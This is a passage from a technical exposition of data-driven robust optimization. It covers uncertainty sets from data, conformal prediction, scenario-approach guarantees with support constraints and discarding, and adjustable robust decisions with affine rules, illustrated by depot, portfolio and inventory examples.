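μ̂·v + t₁‖v‖ + √((1 − ε)/ε) × √(v·(Σ̂ + t₂I)v),

where μ̂ is the sample mean, Σ̂ is the sample covariance matrix, I is the identity matrix, and t₁ and t₂ are the test's thresholds. The corresponding set is an ellipsoid widened by a ball of radius t₁. Apart from the thresholds, the last term is a multiple of the standard deviation of the weighted sum. For a 1% tolerance the multiple is 9.95, compared with 2.33 if the planner knows that the sum is normal. Much of the protection is against distributions with strange shapes that happen to have the right mean and covariances.

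The thresholds can add a lot too. General formulas for them are very cautious because they have to work for any distribution. In one test, Bertsimas and colleagues drew 100,000 observations of two standard normal variables, each with a variance of 1. The general formula gave a t₂ of 2.381, which more than triples the estimated variance. They prefer the *bootstrap*, which draws thousands of new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and measures how much the statistic varies among them. In the same test, it gave a t₂ of 0.013. The bootstrap is strictly valid only as the sample becomes large, though statisticians routinely use it with 100 observations.

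### A portfolio and a queue

Bertsimas and colleagues tested several of their sets on a simulated market of ten independent assets. Every asset has an average return of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, but higher-numbered assets have rarer, larger losses. Asset 1 loses 1.1% nearly half the time, while asset 10 loses 4.6% about one time in 22. The investor sees 500 past returns and sets α and ε to 10%. The table gives the return that each portfolio should exceed with 90% probability.

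| Set | Guaranteed by the set | Cross-validation estimate | True value | Average true value, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate range for each asset | −1.095% | −1.095% | −1.095% | −1.095% |
| Test on weighted sums of returns | −0.699% | −0.373% | −0.373% | −0.411% |
| Mean and covariances | −1.125% | −0.403% | −0.416% | −0.397% |

The set of separate ranges is a box, so the investor again puts everything into a single asset, here asset 1. The set based on the mean and covariances doesn't distinguish the assets, so it leads to roughly equal holdings. The test on weighted sums picks up some of the skew, so the investor holds slightly less of the assets with rare, large losses. A method based on sampled constraints averaged −0.539%.

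The investor in this market also knows the largest possible loss on each asset, and might cut off the part of the mean-and-covariance set that lies beyond those limits. The cut limits the worst return on asset 1 to −1.095%, slightly better than the −1.125% that the uncut set guarantees for the diversified portfolio, so the optimizer switches back to asset 1. The true value is then −1.095%, much worse than with the uncut set. A smaller set never lowers the guaranteed value, but it can lead to a decision that performs worse in practice.

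The second experiment bounds the median waiting time of the tenth customer in a queue. Service takes about 3.0 time units on average, with occasional very long jobs, and customers arrive about 3.4 units apart. The waiting time is the largest of several sums of past service times minus past arrival gaps, so a planner can bound each sum with an uncertainty set and divide the tolerance among the sums. With 10,000 observations, an equal division gives an average bound of 34.6. Choosing the best division lowers it to 25.8, and also limiting how many past customers can matter lowers it to 14.4.

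The best division depends on the data, which would normally invalidate the guarantee, but the guarantee holds here because the same surviving distributions apply to every ε at once. A classical bound by the queueing theorist John Kingman averaged 55.1 on the same data and varied much more between samples. But Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that specialized methods are extremely accurate for this kind of queue, so the experiment mainly shows that new sets can improve an existing robust model.

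### Conformal prediction

Many planners have a forecasting model that makes a new prediction every day, and want a set around each prediction. *Conformal prediction* provides one without assuming a particular distribution. The planner trains the model on part of the data, applies it to n further cases, and gives each case a score that grows with the size of the error. To leave out at most a share ε of outcomes, the planner sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The set for a new prediction contains every outcome whose score would be no higher than that one.

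With 99 cases and ε = 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. The next case's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the set has at least a 90% chance of containing the outcome. This guarantee holds even if the forecasting model is bad, although the sets will be large. The planner does need enough cases, at least 99 for ε = 1%.

The 90% is an average over all situations. A method meets it if it covers the outcome 98% of the time on nine days out of ten and 18% of the time on the tenth. The tenth day could be the day of the storm, when the planner most needs the coverage. Guaranteeing coverage separately in every situation is generally impossible when the situations vary continuously.

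Conformal sets are also built to contain the data, so they can be larger than the decision requires. In *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026) reduce this excess by fitting the set's shape to the decision. Their set is a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. An algorithm adjusts the angles and positions of the sides to minimize the average worst-case loss of the resulting decisions, while the conformal rule determines the set's overall size.

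Minimizing the size of the set is a different aim from minimizing the worst-case cost. Suppose one rectangular set extends 5 units each way along the direction that raises costs and half a unit each way across it, while another extends 1 unit along that direction and 5 units across it. The first has half the area of the second, but the planner needs five times the margin. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, methods that aimed for small sets often produced smaller ones than the team's own method did, but their worst-case costs were not consistently lower.

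The algorithm fits the shape to the cases it has seen, so their scores are too low compared with the next case's score. If the planner reuses those cases to set the size, the set will be too small. Chen and colleagues therefore set the final size with data that wasn't used to fit the shape. With this step, coverage stayed close to the 90% target on all their tasks. Without it, coverage sometimes fell below the target, and the worst-case cost was often about the same either way. Their error bound suggests using more of the data to fit the shape than to set the size, but in their tests coverage also fell below the target when too few cases remained to set the size.

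### Outcomes outside the set

A set with 95% coverage leaves out 5% of outcomes, and some of these may be disastrous. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, ask which action has the lowest expected loss when the decision maker knows only that the outcome lies in the set with probability 1 − ε or more. The worst distribution puts as much probability as it can on the most harmful outcome. If that outcome lies outside the set, the most it can have is ε, and the rest goes to the worst outcome inside. The worst expected loss of an action is therefore

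L_in + ε × max(L_out − L_in, 0),

where L_in is the action's largest loss inside the set and L_out is its largest loss outside.

Suppose a doctor has a set of possible diagnoses with 95% coverage, and all of them are mild. Sending the patient home has a loss of at most 10 if the diagnosis is in the set, but 1,000 if the patient has a serious illness outside it. Ordering another test has a loss of at most 20 inside the set and 100 outside. A doctor who applied the worst-case rule to the set alone would send the patient home. The formula gives 10 + 0.05 × 990 = 59.5 for sending the patient home and 20 + 0.05 × 80 = 24 for the test, so the doctor should order the test.

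Kiyani and colleagues showed in 2025 that the worst-case rule is optimal if the decision maker cares only about a quantile of the loss, such as the level the loss stays below 95% of the time. Such a decision maker doesn't care how bad the loss is in the other 5% of cases. That makes sense for a delivery firm that promises to be on time on 95% of days, but it makes little sense for a doctor.

The difficulty with this rule is that somebody has to say how bad the worst outcome outside the set could be. If losses have no upper limit, every action may look infinitely bad. Even with a limit, the result can depend mostly on a number that the data provide no information about. In the example, the doctor would send the patient home if the loss from a missed serious illness were below 290.

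Wang and Dobriban also derive the prediction sets that suit this rule. For a given action, the best set contains the outcomes with the lowest losses, up to the required probability. That probability can be higher for some patients than for others, as long as the average meets the target. The derivation assumes coverage in every situation separately, which conformal methods generally cannot guarantee. Their practical algorithm guarantees only average coverage. In tests on medical diagnosis and other safety-critical decisions, it still made fewer critical mistakes than the worst-case rule, with the largest reduction where outcomes outside the set carried very high losses.

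### Budgeted sets from a list of observations

A planner could also protect the decision against exactly the recorded cost vectors. For yes-or-no decisions such as choosing a route, this makes almost every problem NP-hard, even when the nominal problem is easy. Budgeted sets avoid that difficulty, and *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* gives a way to fit one to the recorded vectors.

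The method measures the fit with two factors. The factor φ is the smallest number such that every point in the budgeted set is no larger, in any component, than φ times some average of the observed vectors. The factor ψ is the smallest number such that every observed vector is no larger, in any component, than ψ times some point in the budgeted set. If costs and decisions are never negative, then for any decision the worst cost over the budgeted set is at most φ times the worst cost over the list, and the worst cost over the list is at most ψ times the worst cost over the budgeted set. The best decision for the budgeted set therefore has a worst cost over the list of at most φψ times the lowest achievable. In the paper's illustration φ is 1.18 and ψ is 1.32, so that worst cost is at most 56% above the lowest achievable.

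Suppose a courier has records for two roads. On one day they took 10 and 20 minutes, and on another 20 and 10. A budgeted set with base times of 10 minutes, deviations of 10 minutes and Γ = 1 fits perfectly, with both factors equal to 1. With Γ = 2, the set includes a day on which both roads take 20 minutes. The closest average of the records is 15 minutes each, so φ rises to 1.33, which favors a budget of Γ = 1.

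φ is NP-hard to calculate in general, but ψ is easy. The paper minimizes φψ over the base times, deviations and budget, and its faster approximate methods come close to a perfect fit with little computation. The guarantee compares the decision with the best one for the same list, so it includes no violation probability. The guarantee doesn't apply if tomorrow's costs are unlike anything in the records.

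### Choosing the size

Many planners have no natural value for ε or α, and several kinds of set may suit their data. Solving the problem with each set and keeping the one with the best guaranteed value can reject the set that performs best on average. In the portfolio experiment, the mean-and-covariance set had the best average result but would have ranked last. Comparing many sets this way also makes it more likely that the chosen set's guarantee fails. A planner can keep the proof valid by dividing α among the candidates. If five sets each have an α of 2%, all five guarantees hold together with a probability of at least 90%, whichever set the planner picks.

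Bertsimas and colleagues recommend choosing by out-of-sample performance instead. In five-fold cross-validation, the planner divides the data into five parts, builds the set and solves the problem on four, and tests the decision on the fifth. The planner repeats this until each part has served as the test. The planner can compare types of set and values of ε and α in the same way. No proof covers the set chosen this way, but in the portfolio experiment the cross-validation estimates were within about 0.01 percentage points of the true values.

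That experiment scored portfolios by a bad outcome, the return they exceed 90% of the time. Scoring by average performance tends to favor too little protection, because the average is almost flat near the best decision. Suppose a project of size x has an average profit of 100 − 100(x − 1)² and a standard deviation of 50x. Reducing x from 1 to 0.9 lowers the average profit by 1% and the standard deviation by 10%. Cross-validation on the average would show only a slight loss, if it detected the difference at all. The frontier of average performance against sensitivity that Gotoh, Kim and Lim recommend shows this trade-off, but the planner still has to decide how much sensitivity is acceptable, which can't be determined from the data.

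### A stable source

All the probability guarantees in this section assume that the next outcome comes from the same source as the records. The hypothesis tests require independent draws from one distribution. Conformal prediction requires only that the cases be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely, but this still rules out a trend. Real records often fail both conditions. If busy days come in week-long runs, 1,000 consecutive days contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones, and the chi-squared test will reject distributions it should keep.

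A change in the source of the data is worse. If a new shop opens near the depot and one day in five becomes busy, the 131 kg capacity is too small on 20% of days, twice the tolerance. More of the old records would not have helped, since they would have moved the limit closer to 125 kg. The manager can discover the change by counting overflows, but only after some have happened.

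## Guarantees from random samples of constraints

The methods in the previous section use records to build an uncertainty set and then solve the robust problem over it. The *scenario approach* skips the first step. The planner collects N independent cases of the uncertain data, called scenarios, and finds the best decision that satisfies the constraints in all of them, so the list of cases serves as the uncertainty set. The guarantee comes from a limit on how many of the cases can influence the decision. It can't come from the set containing tomorrow's data, because if the data vary continuously, tomorrow's data will almost certainly match none of the cases.

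Suppose the daily load at a depot varies continuously, and the manager sets capacity to the heaviest load in 1,000 recorded days. Let L be the load that only 1% of days exceed. The capacity is below L only if the loads on all 1,000 days were below L, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. The manager can therefore be almost certain that at most 1% of future days will overload the depot, without knowing the distribution of loads.

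Here the tolerance ε is 1%. The confidence parameter β is the probability of drawing a sample whose decision has a violation probability above ε, which is one in 23,000 here. β plays the same role as α in the hypothesis tests.

### Support constraints

A case is a *support constraint* if removing it would change the best decision. For the depot, only the heaviest day is a support constraint. In a convex problem, any mixture of two decisions that satisfy a constraint also satisfies it. Campi and Calafiore prove in *Decision making in an uncertain environment* that a convex problem with d decision variables has at most d support constraints, however many cases the planner collects.

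The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there are more than d support constraints. Removing any one of them allows a decision with a lower objective value. Pick a target below the current best value but above all of these lower values. For each support constraint, mix the current best decision with the better one allowed by removing that constraint, until the mixture's objective value equals the target. The mixture satisfies every constraint except possibly the removed one.

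Any group of d constraints leaves out at least one support constraint, and that constraint's mixture satisfies the whole group at the target cost. The decisions with that cost form a flat space of d − 1 dimensions. By Helly's theorem, convex sets in such a space all share a point if every d of them do, so some decision at the target cost would satisfy every constraint. This is impossible, because that decision would cost less than the best one.

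The limit on support constraints bounds the average risk. If the next case violates the decision, adding it to the sample would change the decision, so it would be a support constraint of the enlarged problem. At most d of the N + 1 cases in that problem are support constraints, and the next case is equally likely to be any of the N + 1. The probability of a violation, averaged over all the samples the planner might have drawn, is therefore at most d/(N + 1).

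### The binomial bound

A planner has only one sample and wants to know how bad an unlucky one could be. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved in 2008 that the probability of drawing a sample whose decision has a violation probability above ε is at most

the sum of C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to d − 1.

This is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The bound is exact for *fully supported* problems, which always have d support constraints, so improving it requires more information about the problem.

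The table shows how many samples a problem with ten decision variables needs when β is 0.00001.

| Tolerance ε | Samples needed | Average violation probability, at most | Time to collect, at one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 285 | 3.5% | 9 months |
| 5% | 581 | 1.7% | 19 months |
| 1% | 2,942 | 0.34% | 8 years |
| 0.5% | 5,895 | 0.17% | 16 years |
| 0.1% | 29,513 | 0.03% | 81 years |

In each row, N times ε is about 29. A tolerance one-tenth the size therefore requires ten times as many samples, so the method is poorly suited to very rare failures unless a computer can generate the cases. Increasing the confidence requires far fewer extra samples. At a tolerance of 1%, reducing β from 0.01 to 0.00001 raises the number of samples only from about 1,870 to 2,942. The earlier bound that Campi and Garatti improved on required 8,675.

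Their illustration is a strip fitted around 1,650 random points in a plane. The strip has a slope, a position and a width, so d is 3, and the planner chooses the strip with the smallest vertical width that contains every point. With a confidence of about 0.99999, this strip also contains at least 99% of the distribution that the points came from. The earlier bound gives a meaningless confidence of −47.4 for the same strip. The smallest circle around the points also has three parameters and gets the same guarantee. For the circle, however, the bound is not exact, because two points at opposite ends of a diameter sometimes determine it.

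The proof begins with fully supported problems, in which exactly one group of d among the m cases supports the decision. A particular group does so if the decision based on that group alone also satisfies the other m − d cases. If that decision has a violation probability of α, it satisfies them all with probability (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ. There are C(m, d) possible groups, all equally likely to be the supporting one, so C(m, d) times the average of (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ must equal 1. This has to hold for every m from d upward, and only one distribution of α satisfies all of these equations. Under that distribution, the probability that α is at most a is aᵈ, whatever the problem. The binomial sum then follows by integration.

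Other problems can have fewer support constraints. For these, Campi and Garatti shift the constraints by tiny random amounts and expand the decision into a ball that touches d of them. The ball violates at least as many constraints as the decision at its center, so the exact formula for the ball gives an upper bound for the decision. They then let the shifts shrink to zero.

### What the method assumes

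The guarantees for ellipsoidal and budgeted sets require the errors within a case to be independent. The scenario approach requires independence only between cases. If each van has its own faulty scale that makes all its parcels look too light, the sampled vans show that shared error and the guarantee accounts for it. The method also covers all the constraints together, so the planner doesn't have to divide the tolerance among them. But N grows with the number of decision variables. For a tolerance of 1% and the same β, a problem with 100 variables needs about 14,800 samples.

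Campi and Calafiore tested the method on a linear program with five variables, ten constraints and independent normal errors in all 50 coefficients. The nominal solution had a cost of −5.39, but it broke at least one constraint in 96.9% of cases. A scenario solution based on 6,690 samples had a cost of −3.28, which is a price of robustness of 39%. It failed in 0.09% of 6.1 million new cases, well below the 1% target, so some of that price came from being more cautious than the target required. The sample size came from an older formula, and under the 2008 theorem fewer than 1,500 samples would have been enough.

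### Discarding samples

More data make the decision more cautious here, because each new case can only add a restriction, whereas with the methods in the previous section more data usually allow a smaller set. A depot manager with 100,000 daily records would have to make room for the heaviest day in 274 years. To limit this, the planner can stop at the N that the tolerance requires, or use all the data and discard some of the most restrictive cases.

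If the depot manager discards the r heaviest days, the violation probability exceeds ε only when at most r of the recorded days were among the heaviest fraction ε of all days. With 1,000 records, a 5% tolerance and a β of 0.00001, the manager can discard 22 days and provide room for the 23rd heaviest. With 10,000 records, the manager can discard about 4% of them, so the extra data now reduce the excess protection.

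With more variables, the planner has a choice of which cases to discard, and could pick a group that happens to make the decision look good. The original guarantee for discarding allows for this by multiplying a binomial sum by C(r + d − 1, r), which is about ten million for ten variables and 20 discarded cases. *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2022) removes this factor by specifying how to discard cases. The planner solves the problem, discards the d support constraints and repeats. If there are fewer than d, a ranking fixed in advance determines which other cases to discard as well. The bound is then the binomial sum with r + d in place of d. At a 5% tolerance, discarding 20 cases requires about 1,170 samples instead of about 1,690.

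Discarding in batches can waste removals on cases that barely affect the objective, so the tighter bound doesn't always lead to a better decision. The theorem also requires the problem to be *non-degenerate*, meaning that the support constraints alone determine the decision. Identical cases can violate this condition. If two recorded days tie for the heaviest, removing either one leaves the decision unchanged, so neither is a support constraint.

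*Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the same theory to prediction sets from machine-learning models, certifying their coverage with a scenario guarantee that accounts for discarded outliers.

### Counting support constraints afterwards

The number of decision variables is only an upper limit on the number of support constraints. In the *wait-and-judge* approach, the planner solves the problem first, counts the support constraints and then calculates the risk. If the count is k, the bound is 1 − t, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

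(β/N) × [the sum of C(m, k)·tᵐ⁻ᵏ for m from k to N − 1] = C(N, k)·tᴺ⁻ᵏ.

Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, apply this to a controller for an aircraft's sideways motion. The problem has 18 design variables and seven uncertain parameters. With 2,000 samples and a β of one in ten million, the 2008 theorem would give a bound of about 2.4%. The solution had only four support constraints, which lowers the bound to 1.53%. Knowing in advance that there could be at most four would have given 1.2%, so counting them only after solving the problem raises the bound fairly little.

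Later versions of this theory replace the convexity requirement with the condition that the decision stays the same when it satisfies a new case's constraint and changes when it violates that constraint. They can therefore cover yes-or-no decisions, for which the number of variables no longer limits the number of support constraints.

Berger and Jungers (2025) point out in *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* that the work of counting support constraints typically grows exponentially with N in hard problems, and that the resulting bound is still conservative. They propose an alternative for planners who solve similar problems repeatedly, such as routing a robot around moving obstacles. After each round, the planner measures the risk of the decision and uses all the results to date to estimate an effective number of support constraints, which determines the next sample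 size. They prove that this finds the right sample size when the true number is constant. The method requires measuring the risk of each decision, which may take many extra samples.

### Several criteria at once

Sometimes a decision has to meet several criteria, each with its own dataset. For example, several companies might share a plan that each checks against its own private records. The *individual risk* Vᵢ is the probability that the plan fails criterion i, and the *joint risk* is the probability that it fails at least one. The obvious way to bound the joint risk is to bound each individual risk separately and add up the bounds.

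*Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Manieri and colleagues, 2026) shows how loose the result can be when the separate bounds for each criterion are added together. In its example, each criterion has 1,000 samples, there are at most 100 support constraints in total, and β is 0.00001. The bound for a single criterion is 15.8%. With about 50 criteria, the separate bounds add up to more than 100%, which is useless. The paper's bound never rises above about 17.2%, however many criteria there are.

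An argument that Campi and Calafiore sketched for two decision makers helps explain this. It combines the first case for every criterion into one bundle, the second cases into another, and so on. The plan passes a bundle only if it meets each criterion on that criterion's case, which has a probability of (1 − V₁)(1 − V₂)...(1 − Vₘ) for m criteria. At most 100 of the 1,000 bundles can support the decision, so the theorem for a single criterion applies and gives a product of at least 1 − 0.158 = 0.842. Since 1 − V is never more than e⁻ⱽ, the individual risks add up to at most −ln(0.842), or 0.172.

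Adding separate bounds is equivalent to using a box set for the risks, and the bundles rule out its worst corner, where every risk reaches its bound at once. Garatti and colleagues extend the result to datasets of different sizes and to support constraints counted afterwards. With 40 criteria, 1,500 samples for each and one support constraint per criterion, the bound on the joint risk falls from 69.7% to 5.5%. The bound stays the same as criteria are added only if the total number of support constraints doesn't grow. That condition is reasonable when all participants share the same decision variables, but not when each new participant adds more. The proofs also assume that the problem is non-degenerate.

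### Certifying properties after the design

A planner may want to check a decision for a property that the design didn't enforce. This usually means testing the decision on new data, but Carè and colleagues found a way to reuse the original sample. The planner counts the sampled cases in which the decision lacks the property, adds the number of support constraints, and uses the total as k in the wait-and-judge formula.

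This works because the planner can treat the count of failures as part of the decision. Removing a case that fails the test changes the count, so that case becomes a support constraint of the enlarged decision. In the aircraft example, the design guaranteed a cost of at most 12.04 in all but 1.53% of cases. The designers then asked how often the cost would exceed 9.63, 80% of that limit. The design failed this stricter test in 71 of the 2,000 cases. Adding the four support constraints gives 75, for which the formula gives a risk of at most 6.94%.

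The method also helps when the real goal is too hard to optimize. In a second example, Carè and colleagues wanted a controller that would bring an inverted pendulum upright quickly and without much oscillation. They optimized a simpler measure instead, then checked the real requirement on the same 2,000 cases. The probability of failing it was at most about 14%, or at most 2.2% for a version that allowed slower settling.

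This helps most when data are scarce. If a simulator can produce new cases with little computation, the planner can test the decision on millions of them, as Campi and Calafiore did.

### When the source changes

Like the guarantees in the previous section, these hold only while the source of the data stays the same. If the sample comes from a simulator, they apply to conditions in the simulator. If the same scale weighed every sampled van and had a constant error, the sample contains no information about that error.

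A planner who can bound the change in advance still keeps part of the guarantee. Campi and Calafiore consider a new distribution that makes no event more than *a* times as likely as before. The violation probability is then at most *a* times the old bound, so if busy days become four times as common and no event's probability grows by more than that, a 1% bound becomes 4% at worst. But if something happens that was impossible under the old distribution, no value of *a* is large enough.

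Another way to measure the change is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average amount by which the old cases have to move to produce the new distribution. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) protects a decision against every sampled case and everything within a chosen radius of it. A shift in the distribution then increases the risk by an amount that depends on the size of the shift divided by this radius. Suppose the depot manager adds 10 kg to every recorded load, and loads later shift by an average of 0.2 kg. Loads can have shifted by more than 10 kg on at most 2% of days, so the shift adds at most 2 percentage points to the risk.

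Provable guarantees are extremely hard to get without some such link between the old and new distributions, as *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) acknowledges for electric cars that serve as a shared battery. They may be even harder to get for value functions, which have no obvious distribution to sample from.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) measures the effect of such changes on a different kind of sample-based certificate, for classifiers that may decline to answer. When the share of queries outside the classifier's scope rose to 30%, the precision of an unchanged policy fell to 75%. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix restored precision to 94%, but coverage fell to 46%. Reweighting can't help if the correct answers change while the queries look the same. After a 10% change of this kind, a classifier recalibrated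 on new labels declined every query. Monitoring detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11% of the time.

### How bad a violation can be

A violation probability makes no distinction between a depot that is 1 kg over its limit and one that is 100 kg over. Carè and colleagues partly address this by certifying a series of loss thresholds after the design, which gives upper and lower bounds on the distribution of losses. They used 1,000 samples to design a sequence of inputs that steers an uncertain system toward a target. The strict solution, which had to respect its limit in every sampled case, ended within 0.15 of the target in all of them. A second solution, which could exceed its limit at a penalty, ended within 0.07 in all but 18 cases. Its results were mostly below 0.05, while the strict solution's were mostly above, but it may have a heavier tail of bad results.

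The thresholds can't describe results worse than any in the sample. With a β of 0.00001, up to 1.1% of future days could be heavier than the heaviest of the manager's 1,000 recorded days, and the manager can't tell from the records how much heavier those days could be.

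## Decisions that can wait for information

The methods described so far protect a decision that the planner makes once, before seeing any of the data. Some of the caution they require comes from this timing, and choosing a better uncertainty set would not remove it.

Suppose a firm makes n products and doesn't know the demand for each one, but the total is always 10 units, perhaps because ten customers each buy one item. If the firm has to fix its production in advance, it must make 10 units of every product, or 10n in all, just as the two depots each had to stock a full tonne. If it can produce after seeing the orders, it makes exactly 10. With 50 products, committing early multiplies production by 50. The firm can't fix this by shrinking the uncertainty set, since every demand in the set can occur.

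The information also has to arrive early enough. Suppose the firm makes the products one at a time and sees the demand for each only after making it. It makes 10 units of the first product, and if four customers buy that product, it needs at most 6 units of the second. In the worst case, nobody buys anything until the last product, and the firm makes 10n units. But if each customer is equally likely to want any product, the firm makes 5n + 5 units on average. With 50 products, that is 255 units instead of 500.

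### Choosing rules instead of numbers

A *wait-and-see decision* is one that the planner makes after observing some of the uncertain data. Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues (2004), in *Adjustable robust solutions of uncertain linear programs*, extended robust optimization to problems that mix such decisions with ones the planner has to make immediately. In the two-stage case, the planner chooses x, observes the data u and then chooses y. Power companies do this when they commit plants a day ahead and adjust output later. The *adjustable robust counterpart* is

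min over x of max over u in U of min over y of (c·x + g·y), subject to A(u)x + By ≥ b(u).

In the basic robust counterpart, the planner chooses x and y together, before the maximum over u. Here the choice of y comes last, so it can depend on u. We can therefore also think of the planner as choosing a function y(u), called a decision rule, at the start:

minimize t, subject to c·x + g·y(u) ≤ t and A(u)x + By(u) ≥ b(u) for every u in U.

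With more than two stages, each decision has its own rule, which may use only the data available when the decision is made. An order placed in week 5 can depend on demand in weeks 1 to 4, but not on demand in week 6.

Some variables in a model should be allowed to depend on the data even if every real decision is fixed. Suppose the firm stocks one unit of each of ten products and pays $1 for every unit by which demand differs from stock. A linear model represents this cost with one extra variable per product, which must be at least as large as the mismatch. If these variables are fixed in advance, each must cover its product's largest possible mismatch, which is 9 units, and the model gives a worst-case cost of $90. The true worst case is $18, when one product sells ten units and the other nine sell none. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2006), in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, call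 these *analysis variables* and point out that there is no reason to fix them.

### When waiting lowers the worst case

If demand for each of n products could lie anywhere between 0 and 10, independently of the others, the firm would need 10n units in the worst case even if it produced after seeing demand. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) calls this kind of uncertainty *constraint-wise*, meaning that the data in each constraint vary independently of the data in the others. Under constraint-wise uncertainty, waiting never improves the worst case for linear problems with bounded decisions and a convex uncertainty set.

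Nemirovski's lecture *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* proves this by contradiction. Suppose no fixed plan achieves a cost of t. Then every fixed plan fails some constraint for some data in the set. A standard result in convex analysis gives a weighted average of finitely many of these failures that rules out every plan. Because each constraint has its own data, we can average the harmful data for each constraint separately and combine the averages into one case in the set. No plan achieves t in that case, even one chosen with full knowledge of the data. Marandi and den Hertog's *When are static and adjustable robust optimization problems with constraint-wise uncertainty equivalent?* gives other conditions under which the two worst cases are equal.

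Waiting can still lower the average cost. If the independent demands average 5 units each, a firm that produces to order makes 5n units on average, half as many as under the fixed plan.

When constraints share data, even one uncertain number can make committing early arbitrarily worse than waiting. In an example from Nemirovski's lecture, the planner minimizes x subject to y ≥ ½ux + 1 and x ≥ (2 − u)y, where u lies between 0 and 0.99. A fixed y has to satisfy the first constraint when u is 0.99 and the second when u is 0, so x must be at least 200. If y can respond to u, an x of 4 is enough. As the upper limit on u approaches 1, the x required with a fixed y grows without bound, while 4 remains enough with an adjustable y.

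### Why the exact problem is hard

A general decision rule is a function of many variables, and a computer can't search through all such functions. Restricting the search to a rich family doesn't help much, because even a single polynomial of degree 10 in 20 variables has about 30 million coefficients.

Even the worst-case cost of a known response can be hard to find. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski trace the difficulty to MAXCUT, the problem of splitting a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Suppose each point is a site with a demand error between −1 and 1, and the firm pays the difference in error between each pair of linked sites. In the worst case, every site's error is −1 or 1, and the firm pays 2 for each link between a high site and a low one. Finding that case means solving MAXCUT, which is NP-hard.

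The problem is easy if the set consists of a short list of scenarios and their weighted averages, and the coefficients of the later decisions are certain. The planner then chooses one later decision for each scenario, and for a weighted average of scenarios uses the same weighted average of their decisions. But a box set for demand in 24 periods has 2²⁴ corners, about 17 million, and each would need its own later decision. Dynamic programming, which works backward from the last period, can solve some small multistage problems exactly, but Nemirovski considers four products already too many for it in a simple inventory model.

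### Affine rules

Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues restrict the later decisions to *affine* functions of the observed data, y(u) = p + Qu. The planner chooses p and Q before seeing the data, and the data then determine y.

This makes the problem manageable when it has *fixed recourse*, meaning that the coefficients of the later decisions, B and g, are certain. The term By(u) then becomes Bp + BQu, which is linear in u, so the planner can use the same methods as for an ordinary robust counterpart. If B were uncertain, the constraints would contain products of uncertain numbers and the problem would be intractable in general, although Nemirovski shows how to solve it when the set is an ellipsoid.

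For the firm with n products, write the production of product i as

yᵢ(d) = pᵢ + qᵢ₁d₁ + ... + qᵢₙdₙ.

For every set of non-negative demands that total 10, the sum of the yᵢ must be at most t, and each yᵢ must be at least dᵢ. Both conditions are linear in the demands, so they hold throughout the set if they hold at its corners. At corner k, all ten customers want product k, and production of product i is pᵢ + 10qᵢₖ. The affine counterpart is therefore to minimize t subject to

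- (p₁ + 10q₁ₖ) + ... + (pₙ + 10qₙₖ) ≤ t for every k
- pₖ + 10qₖₖ ≥ 10 for every k
- pᵢ + 10qᵢₖ ≥ 0 for every k and every i other than k.

This is an ordinary linear program with n² + n + 1 variables and n² + n constraints. For any k, adding up the second and third lines shows that total production at corner k is at least 10, so t can't be below 10. Setting every qᵢᵢ to 1 and the other p's and q's to zero achieves t = 10. Under this rule, the firm makes what customers order. If the firm can't respond, every q is zero, each pₖ must be at least 10, and t is 10n.

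No other rule could do better than an affine rule on a set of this shape, called a simplex. A simplex has so few corners that an affine rule can match any other rule's values at all of them. Because the constraints are linear, they then hold throughout the set. Most sets have too many corners to list, but duality replaces each worst case with a few extra variables, as it did for the budgeted margin.

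### The inventory experiment

Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues tested affine rules on a warehouse supplied by three factories over 24 two-week periods. Expected demand follows a seasonal curve between 500 and 1,500 units per period. Unit costs follow the same curve, and the second and third factories cost 1.5 and 2 times as much as the first. Each factory can make up to 567 units per period and 13,600 in total, and the warehouse must always hold between 500 and 2,000 units. Each order can depend on demand in all earlier periods, so the affine rules have 900 coefficients.

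De Ruiter, Brekelmans and den Hertog (2015) repeated the experiment in *The impact of the existence of multiple adjustable robust solutions*. They found that many affine rules achieve the lowest worst-case cost, but their average costs differ widely.

| Possible error in demand | Lowest worst-case cost | Average cost, best such rule | Average cost, solver's first rule | Average cost, worst such rule |
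|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 35,105 | 33,932 | 35,105 | 35,105 |
| 5% | 36,389 | 34,073 | 35,953 | 36,389 |
| 10% | 38,990 | 34,416 | 38,136 | 38,990 |
| 20% | 44,273 | 35,077 | 40,174 | 42,766 |

A fixed production plan is feasible only at the 2.5% uncertainty level, where it costs 35,279. Expected demand totals 24,000 units, so at 2.5% the actual total can vary over a range of 1,200 units, which fits within the 1,500 units between the warehouse's two limits. At 5% the range is 2,400 units, and any fixed plan will sometimes leave the warehouse too full or too empty. Affine rules can correct for past errors, so the warehouse may only have to absorb the error from the latest period. Even at 20%, that error has a range of at most 600 units.

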